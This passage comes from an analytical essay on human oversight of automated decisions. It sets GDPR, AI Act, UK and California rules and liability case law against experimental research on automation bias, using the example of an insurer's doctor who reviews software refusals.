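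These requirements closely match the control and knowledge conditions. Sterz and colleagues call the authority to overrule "causal power", and a reviewer can't consider factors beyond the program's inputs unless she has epistemic access to them. The insurer's doctor has the authority, but she doesn't see the surgeon's letter, which is the kind of factor the guidance describes. A regulator applying the guidance would have good grounds for calling her refusals automated, although a court would not have to agree.

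In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal clarifies that a company may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. If adopted, the change would make it easier for an insurer to argue that automation is necessary for its contracts, but the insurer would still have to comply with the rules on health data.

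### The patient's right to an explanation

If a decision does count as automated, the person affected can demand an explanation of it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her finances as too weak. The agency that made the assessment told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but would not say more, citing trade secrecy. The Austrian court that heard her case thought the information she received suggested she was creditworthy.

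The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be short and clear enough for her to use when contesting the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The company owes an explanation however complicated the software is. If it claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

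The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if the data about her had been different. This is similar to the explanation Baum, Mantel and colleagues want, but less demanding, because it need not give the weight of each reason.

If the program refused the patient's operation because the request came on the old paper form, the words "actually applied" would bar the insurer from explaining the refusal by saying he has had too little physiotherapy, which is true but misleading. To explain it properly, the insurer would have to tell him that applying online would have changed the result, and it can't know that unless somebody has tested whether the form affects the program's decisions.

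The GDPR guarantees this right to information "at least" where a decision is automated in the sense of Article 22. If the insurer gives its doctor an hour and a full file, the patient gets a better review but may lose his clearest right to learn how the program worked, because the decision may no longer count as automated. The loss is small if the doctor reached her own view and can explain it, but larger if she disagreed with the program and deferred to its record, because her own reasons then don't explain the refusal.

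Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. For many high-risk systems, a person who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it and its main elements, whether or not a human took part.

### What the AI Act requires for oversight

The AI Act's rules on oversight apply only to high-risk systems, and the insurer's program may not be one. The Act's list covers software that assesses risks and sets prices in health insurance, and software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for healthcare services. It does not expressly mention a private insurer's decision about whether to pay for an operation. A public health fund could therefore have to follow the oversight rules even if a private insurer using the same program does not. We therefore assume that the doctor works for a public fund.

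The fund has time to prepare. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring and access to benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. This Omnibus is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

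Article 14 mainly governs how the provider designs the system. The provider must enable people to oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risk, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The article lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

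The doctor must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. This is part of the knowledge condition. The provider would have to tell her that the summaries can leave out scanned letters. But she could have all the understanding this clause requires and still not know whether the refusal in front of her is based on an incomplete summary.

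The reviewer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Sterz and colleagues would place this under self-control, but she may be aware of the bias and still be unable to resist it, just as a doctor may know she is too tired to concentrate and still be unable to.

The reviewer must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "refuse, 0.91", she should know whether this means 91 per cent of such refusals were correct or only that the case scored above a threshold. The clause mentions interpretation tools but does not guarantee her the program's reasons, so it might not have helped Herbert, the personnel manager who couldn't tell why the hiring system left April out.

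The reviewer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse what it recommends. This requirement is almost the same as the philosophers' control condition. A design that made her a trivial monitor, unable to approve the treatment, would be hard to reconcile with this clause.

Finally, she must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. A doctor who handles single files has no obvious use for a stop button, but a supervisor could use one when refusals for one illness suddenly triple. Since the article covers whoever has the task of oversight, the fund could divide these abilities between the two. It would then have to make sure that a doctor who notices a pattern can reach the supervisor.

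Article 14 has a special rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two checkers are useful if they make different mistakes. If each misses one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss the same false match one time in a hundred. But if both trust the software for the same reason, they may miss almost as many as one checker would alone.

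Under Article 26, the fund, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Competence and training help meet the knowledge condition, and authority helps meet the control condition. The article doesn't mention time, workload or access to the full file, so the word "support" has to cover them. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures.

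The fund's lawyer could argue that this freedom includes setting a quota of 240. The patient's lawyer could reply that a doctor who needs ten minutes a file and gets two does not have the necessary support. The patient's lawyer has the better argument, because a freedom to organise oversight can't sensibly include making it impossible. But the fund could reasonably say that the text doesn't specify the limit.

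Other parts of Article 26 place duties on the deployer that no reviewer could fulfil alone. To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A fund that scans surgeons' letters into a format the program can't read may fail to do this. The deployer must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and suspend use when the risk is serious. It would then have a process for handling the doctor's reports of missing letters.

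The Act requires the deployer to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them. A patient might ask the doctor to account for her decision a year later, when the logs may already have been deleted. The logs would also record what the software did but not why she agreed with it, so a fund could keep every log the Act requires and still have no record that would help her answer the patient.

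Neither article regulates what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. A deployer could train its doctors well, give them authority and pay them a bonus for every refusal without breaching the oversight clauses, though other laws might forbid this.

A company that breaches its obligations under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The doctor faces no such fine for reviewing poorly, because the fund is the deployer and she works under its authority.

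### Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This supports a similar conclusion to SCHUFA, because a doctor who relies entirely on the program's assessment of a patient has a weak claim to meaningful involvement.

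The consequences are milder than in the EU. British companies may now automate many significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Decisions that rely on sensitive data, including health data, are still more tightly restricted, so the insurer would still care whether its doctor's part is meaningful.

The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. A minister could in principle declare that two minutes is enough. This would change the legal status of the doctor's refusals, but she wouldn't know any more about the patients.

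In 2024, after lawsuits accused UnitedHealth and Cigna of letting software refuse claims, California passed a law on insurers' use of such software. The law, in effect since January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may make those decisions. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances.

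This is closer to the philosophers' knowledge condition than anything in Article 14, because it lists what the reviewer must know about the particular patient. The surgeon's letter is the treating provider's recommendation, so a doctor who signs without reading it has not made the decision the law requires, even if the program did not tell her it existed. The law also forbids insurers to use tools that base determinations solely on data about groups of patients, which Susienka would welcome.

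The rule applies to medical necessity, so it fits the insurer's split between 200 plain exclusions and 40 harder cases. If a policy excludes cosmetic surgery, the insurer can refuse to pay for it without judging whether anyone needs it. A physician would have to review the 40 harder cases properly, which one doctor has time to do in a day. The insurer might be tempted to describe more of its refusals as exclusions. A patient who suspected this would have to dispute how his refusal was classified before he could argue about his treatment.

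California has gone less far on dismissals. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. From January 2027, regulations from the state's privacy agency require the businesses they cover to give workers notice and information when software replaces human judgement in a dismissal, and generally to let them opt out or appeal to a person.

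Under the regulations, a decision falls outside these rules if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These requirements cover the knowledge and control conditions. They also require the person to carry out the review, whereas Article 14 requires only that she be able to. An employer who wants to avoid the rules therefore has to show what the manager did, and a job description won't be enough.

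### What *Loomis* left to the judge

Unlike the insurer's doctor, judges have time, independence and a duty to give reasons in public. But *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, shows that they can still lack the knowledge they need. Eric Loomis, charged over a drive-by shooting, denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report to the sentencing judge included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

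Loomis argued that this denied him due process because the company kept its method secret and the scores described groups rather than him as an individual. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

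The court also required the scores to carry a written warning to judges that the method is a trade secret, that the scores rely on data about groups, that nobody had validated the program for Wisconsin's population, and that studies had raised questions about whether it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

This gives the judge full control but much less knowledge. He has been warned to be careful, but he can't tell from the warning whether this defendant's score is too high or by how much. If the score suggests a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, he could treat it as 50 or 30, or ignore it, and still be following the warning. On Lange's account, he should not defer to the program, because nobody had shown that it worked for Wisconsin's population.

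The sentencing judge later said that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court relied on this. If he was right, the score made no difference, so it did Loomis no harm but also served no purpose, as Baum, Mantel and colleagues' dilemma predicts. But a judge may not know what sentence he would have given without seeing the score, and an appeal court cannot check. The requirement to give independent reasons is the more valuable safeguard, because Loomis can at least challenge those reasons, even if the score influenced the judge who wrote them.

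### Who pays the patient

The GDPR and the AI Act mostly punish organisations. A patient who has suffered lasting harm might also seek compensation from the doctor, the insurer or the provider.

A claim against the doctor would normally be for negligence. Legal systems differ on whether an insurer's doctor owes a duty of care to a patient she never treats, but this section assumes that she does. English courts apply the *Bolam* test of 1957, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. Since the *Bolitho* case of 1997, judges can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. The test makes it safer for her to follow ordinary practice than to follow an unusual recommendation from a program. But if every insurer gives its doctors two minutes per review, that practice may start to look responsible. The patient would then have to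 argue under *Bolitho* that a review that leaves out the evidence has no logical basis.

Negligence law takes some account of control and knowledge, because the test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen and done. It takes less account of the particular person's abilities. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. She was doing her best and could not have met that standard, so she was liable without being to blame. The court halved the friend's compensation because he was supposed to be supervising her and could reach the handbrake.

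*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* applied a similar standard to hospitals in 1986. A junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery and asked a senior colleague to check it. The colleague missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal judged doctors by the post they held and not by their personal experience, so being new was no excuse. But it found that the junior had done enough by asking for help, and that the senior doctor had been negligent. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial because it was unclear whether the error had caused the baby's blindness.)

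If a court treated the insurer's doctor like the senior colleague in *Wilsher*, she would risk being found negligent, because others rely on her to catch mistakes. The comparison is unfair if the senior colleague had everything he needed to see the error and she did not. She has a better defence if she reported that the summaries left out letters and asked for more time, as the junior doctor asked for a check. The law here supports Kiener's emphasis on precautions and gives a doctor who can't fix the process a strong reason to complain about it in writing.

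Under vicarious liability, the insurer would usually have to compensate the patient for its doctor's negligence even if its managers had done nothing wrong. This is a fairly harmless form of liability without control, since the employer profits from the work, can buy insurance and can change the process. But the law doesn't always leave the cost with the organisation. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer's insurer recover the compensation from a lorry driver who had negligently injured his own father. Insurers have since largely agreed not to use this power.

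In the United States, many patients can't get full compensation from anyone involved in refusing them coverage. Juan Davila's doctor prescribed a painkiller, but the insurer Aetna would not pay for it, and he had a severe reaction to the alternative. He sued under Texas law. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal law on employee benefits blocked such claims. A patient insured through an employer can generally recover the benefit the insurer should have paid, but not damages for harm caused by the refusal, and the responsibility of the person who signed the refusal hardly affects this.

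A patient in the EU may soon be able to claim against the provider. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for death, injury and certain other damage that a defect causes, even if they were not careless. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient would still have to persuade a court that the program is unsafe, and not just inaccurate, because its summary omits a surgeon's letter.

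Under the Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is also not reduced because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm, so the provider cannot lower what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor. If the program dropped the letter and the doctor carelessly signed, the provider may owe the patient full compensation and can then try to recover some of it from others. This rule agrees with the view that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm.

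In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second liability law for AI, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier. In some circumstances, once a victim had shown that a company broke a duty of care, courts would have presumed that this fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

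The proposal might not have helped the insurer's patient anyway. Its preamble excluded cases where an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision. The stated reason was that the harm can then be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That is plausible when a doctor reads the file and weighs the advice, but wrong when she sees only the program's summary, because the patient still has to find out what the program left out and why. Under such a rule, the doctor's signature would have made the patient's claim harder to prove by making the insurer's process look more human.

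### Placing liability where the control is

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the opposite approach when a human is present but not in control. While an authorised self-driving feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator instead. The person keeps duties they can still carry out, such as insuring the car and taking over when the car properly signals them to. A similar rule for the insurer's doctor would protect her from liability for letters the program did not show her, but not for carelessness with the information she had.

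British financial regulation goes further, requiring banks and insurers to give each senior manager a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, used its powers over senior managers to fine Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. The regulator faulted him for relying on the supplier's assurances without making sure that TSB had properly checked whether the supplier was ready. He had not written the software or made the technical errors.

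The equivalent person at the insurer would be the head of claims. She would face a similar case if she accepted the provider's promise that the summaries were complete and never had anyone compare them with the files. The regulator would have to show that her firm had broken a rule and that a reasonable person in her job would have tested the summaries, but not that she knew about the surgeon's letter. This test fits the control and knowledge conditions better than a rule that holds whoever signed liable, because it bases liability on choices she had the time and power to make.

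Under this regime, the patient could still sue the doctor for negligence, and her licensing body could investigate whether she should have signed. But the written statement of responsibilities would help her defence by showing that somebody else had the job of setting the quota and checking the program.

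## Controlled experiments: do reviewers catch errors?

The AI Act and California's insurance law both rely on a person to notice when software is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people do this by giving them an automated aid, making it fail on purpose and counting the failures they catch. Much of this research concerns automation bias.

### Errors of omission and commission

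*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. The insurer's doctor makes a commission error if she signs a wrong refusal without opening the file. She makes an omission error if she leaves an urgent request at the bottom of the pile because the program failed to flag it.

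Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, keeping it on course with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

The aid also gave wrong instructions about another six events. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, even though Skitka had told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94.

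Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid improved overall performance, although the students were poor at catching its errors.

### What a reviewer changes in 1,000 cases

Suppose the insurer's program recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. The doctor catches 15 of the 50 but also reverses 19 of the 950 correct ones. The number of errors rises from 50 to 54 (35 wrongful refusals and 19 undue payments). But if a wrongful refusal counts five times as much as an undue payment, the weighted harm falls from 250 to 194 (35 × 5 + 19). Her review reduces harm as long as a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.27 times (19 ÷ 15) as bad as an undue payment.

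*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying reviewers with signal detection theory. The theory separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs) from response bias (how readily they report an error).

In the simplest version, each file gives the doctor a weaker or stronger impression that the refusal is wrong, and she overrides the program when that impression passes a threshold. The strengths of her impressions for wrong refusals and for correct ones form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The doctor overrides 30 per cent of wrong refusals and 2 per cent of correct ones. Converting each percentage to a position on a standard bell curve gives d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.02) = −0.52 + 2.05 = 1.53.

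She can lower her threshold without becoming better at recognising errors. The table shows what would happen at several thresholds if d′ stayed at 1.53, and if fuller files let her catch twice as many errors with no more false alarms.

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals reversed | Errors remaining | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| Overrides only when almost certain | 6 | 3 | 47 | 223 |
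| The doctor in the example | 15 | 19 | 54 | 194 |
| Overrides more readily | 23 | 48 | 75 | 183 |
| Overrides at the slightest doubt | 30 | 95 | 115 | 195 |
| Same caution, fuller files | 30 | 19 | 39 | 119 |

At the reviewer's present sensitivity, no threshold brings the weighted harm much below 183. Telling her to be more suspicious can therefore help very little, and it can increase the harm if she becomes too suspicious. The insurer can reduce harm much more by showing her the evidence that separates wrong refusals from correct ones.

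The value of her review also depends on how accurate the program is. Suppose the provider improved it so that only 10 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong. With the same two percentages, the doctor would catch 3 of these and reverse about 20 correct refusals. The weighted harm would be 50 without her review and about 55 with it, so her review, which reduced harm before, would now slightly increase it.

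These calculations assume that somebody knows which refusals are wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that a reviewer looking for unfairness first needs a standard of fairness. Suppose the program refuses 30 per cent of requests from older patients and 20 per cent from younger ones. This breaks a rule that both groups should face the same refusal rate. But if older patients request excluded treatments more often, the program may still satisfy a rule that valid requests should have the same chance of approval in both groups. An override could then be a correct catch under the first rule and a false alarm under the second.

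The law is unclear about whose standard applies. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether the provider's interpretation of fairness binds the deployer's reviewer, and warns that the accepted answer may change over time. It concludes that expert testimony is currently the only workable way to prove automation bias in a legal dispute.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

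Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists were the least affected, but they still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

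*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying these figures directly to clinics because the radiologists were not using a real product. The figures also compare results with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

Wrong AI advice can affect where doctors look as well as what they conclude. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the radiologists looked at it less often and for less time, and the median share of cancers they detected fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Asking them to think harder about what they saw would not have helped much if they had barely looked at the cancer.

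Training in AI does not eliminate the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 44 trained physicians received advice from a language model. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent among those who received error-free advice and 73.3 per cent among those whose advice contained errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

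A program can lead reviewers into some errors and still help overall. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians used written reports to classify deposits in the arteries of the neck. With a language model's help, they made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88. But in 33 of 800 readings, they had been right without the model and were wrong with it.

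Doctors may also ignore a program that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists reported on 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI identified every severe case, but the cardiologists did not diagnose the condition more often when they had its help. They did work faster and agree with each other more. The research team included people from the company behind the software, who had no obvious motive to report that it did not improve diagnosis.

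### Judging the case first

A common suggestion for preventing automation bias is to have reviewers reach their own decision before seeing the recommendation, which psychologists call a form of cognitive forcing. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested this with 48 participants, who classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes the participants as physicians, but 18 of them were final-year medical students.

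The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests. They then edited its advice so that it got worse over 40 recordings. It was correct on nine of the first ten, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

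Half the participants saw the advice before they heard the recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last ten. Judging before seeing the advice did not prevent this decline. In the last ten, participants who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The margin of error on this difference is about 14 percentage points, by a rough calculation from the reported spread of scores. The difference may therefore be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that judging first helps.

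The initial answers of those who judged first did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. After the first ten recordings, these answers were better than the ones they gave with the AI's help, which means some of them changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. The participants' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the system, even though those answers were as good as before. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked about changes, only 18 said they had noticed the decline.

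Once the AI started to fail, the participants did better than the AI alone, so they were catching some of its errors. But they did worse than people working without it. A hospital with similar results that compared its doctors only with the software would conclude that oversight was working, even though its patients would have been better off without the software.

The AI's accuracy in the experiment fell from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, which rarely happens in real systems. Every participant went through the same decline in the same order, so the researchers could not separate the effect of worse advice from effects such as tiredness. Earlier evidence was more favourable to cognitive forcing. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice in a task about choosing healthier ingredients for a meal.

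An early judgement gives the reviewer something to compare with the recommendation, but she still needs a reason to prefer her own view when they differ. Requiring one may still be worthwhile, because if the insurer's doctor writes down her reasons before she sees the program's answer, the patient can later ask about the doctor's own reasons. Schlicker and colleagues add that the habit of judging first might help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

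### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers stop a program from discriminating in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants, who added up numbers under time pressure and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender.

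Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, or how much money that applicant had returned.

One group of professionals chose without help. Another had a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. A third had a "generic" program that took both into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers explained the difference and warned those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

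The warning did not work, since the professionals followed the generic program as closely as the fair one. Those who chose without help favoured women and Germans. With the fair program, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic program, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

Yet these reviewers often overrode the program. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the program. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this "algorithm aversion" rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the programs partly to suit their own preferences, and the generic program still shifted their choices in the direction of its bias. Reviewers who often override a program therefore do not necessarily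 correct its faults.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The professionals had the authority to override and knew about the risk of bias, so they largely met the control and knowledge conditions. They may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, since they were paid for picking productive or trustworthy applicants and not for being fair. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override.

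### When people and programs do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The 0.23 gap widened slightly, to 0.27, when they had to choose between fixed options, as the insurer's doctor does.

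The effect of combining people with AI depended on which did better alone. When people did, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's, by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People were 81 per cent accurate at classifying birds alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. They were only 55 per cent accurate at spotting fake reviews alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

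Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. So if an insurer bought a program because it was more accurate than the insurer's doctors, the doctors' overrides would probably make decisions less accurate, though not necessarily more harmful.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that it made no significant difference on average whether the program explained its recommendation to the reviewer or stated how confident it was. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and likewise found that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias. They found that making people put more effort into verification does help.

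In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this view is too pessimistic. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without such feedback, participants have little chance to discover when the AI tends to be wrong.

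When people received explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When they received both, it did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied only feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result. Still, it is plausible that feedback helps, and the insurer's doctor gets almost none. She would hear about a wrongful refusal only if the patient appealed and somebody told her the outcome. The insurer could change this by having a colleague read a random sample of her full files each week and show her what she missed.

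### Making reviewers account for their decisions

If people follow automated advice because checking takes effort, they might check more when they expect to have to justify their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported early evidence for this from two groups of participants.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But when the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

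We should be cautious about this finding, because the researchers did not choose which pilots felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without one causing the other. Airline pilots also answer to an employer, a regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter's instruction may not have made them feel much more accountable.

The best evidence that accountability itself can help comes from an experiment with students, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for particular aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to participants failing to consider other information and believing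 that the aid had better judgement.

This result does not suggest that holding reviewers accountable for speed would help. An insurer that questions its doctor about how many files she cleared each day is holding her accountable for working quickly, which conflicts with checking.

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically under two conditions. They learn of it before they form an opinion, and they expect a well-informed audience whose views they do not know, which cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and which has a legitimate reason to ask. People tend to tell an audience what they know it wants to hear, and to defend what they did once they have committed themselves.

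Many organisations hold reviewers accountable in nearly the opposite way. Suppose the insurer asks its doctor to explain herself only when she overrides the program. She then knows which answer her managers prefer, and she can avoid their questions by agreeing with it. If nobody asks about a refusal until a patient sues, she will by then be looking for reasons to defend it. The insurer would do better to tell her each morning that a colleague will pick five of the day's decisions at random, approvals and refusals alike, and ask how she reached them.

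Later experiments are few and small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) studied 40 people who shared a task with an AI system. Accountability made them share more resources, a result more relevant to teamwork than to catching errors. Wilkins noted in a 2019 thesis that there was little research on accountability in work with automation.

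Even so, people recommend making practising doctors feel accountable. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch said that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. His mammography experiment did not test this, and the pilots' results suggest that professionals may respond less than students do.

In the student experiments, participants could also see accurate gauges that contradicted the aid, so they could avoid errors by checking the gauges. Accountability gives people a reason to use evidence they already have. The insurer's doctor has no comparable evidence that a letter is missing from the summary.

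Adding a second reviewer does not appear to reduce errors when the two work together. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt found that pairs working as a crew were just as likely as people working alone to miss events (omission errors) and follow wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The AI Act requires two people to check biometric matches separately, which might work better because neither could rely on the other to be watching.

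### From the laboratory to a working day

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors at work than in most of these experiments, because errors should be much rarer at work and people tend to miss what they rarely encounter. Almost a third of the later suggestions in the mammography study were wrong, whereas an insurer might hope for one wrong refusal in a hundred. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

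These experiments also tend to be short. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of these jumps. The insurer's doctor works for eight hours, and a reviewer who catches errors well in a 40-case experiment may catch far fewer in the last 40 of the doctor's 240 files.

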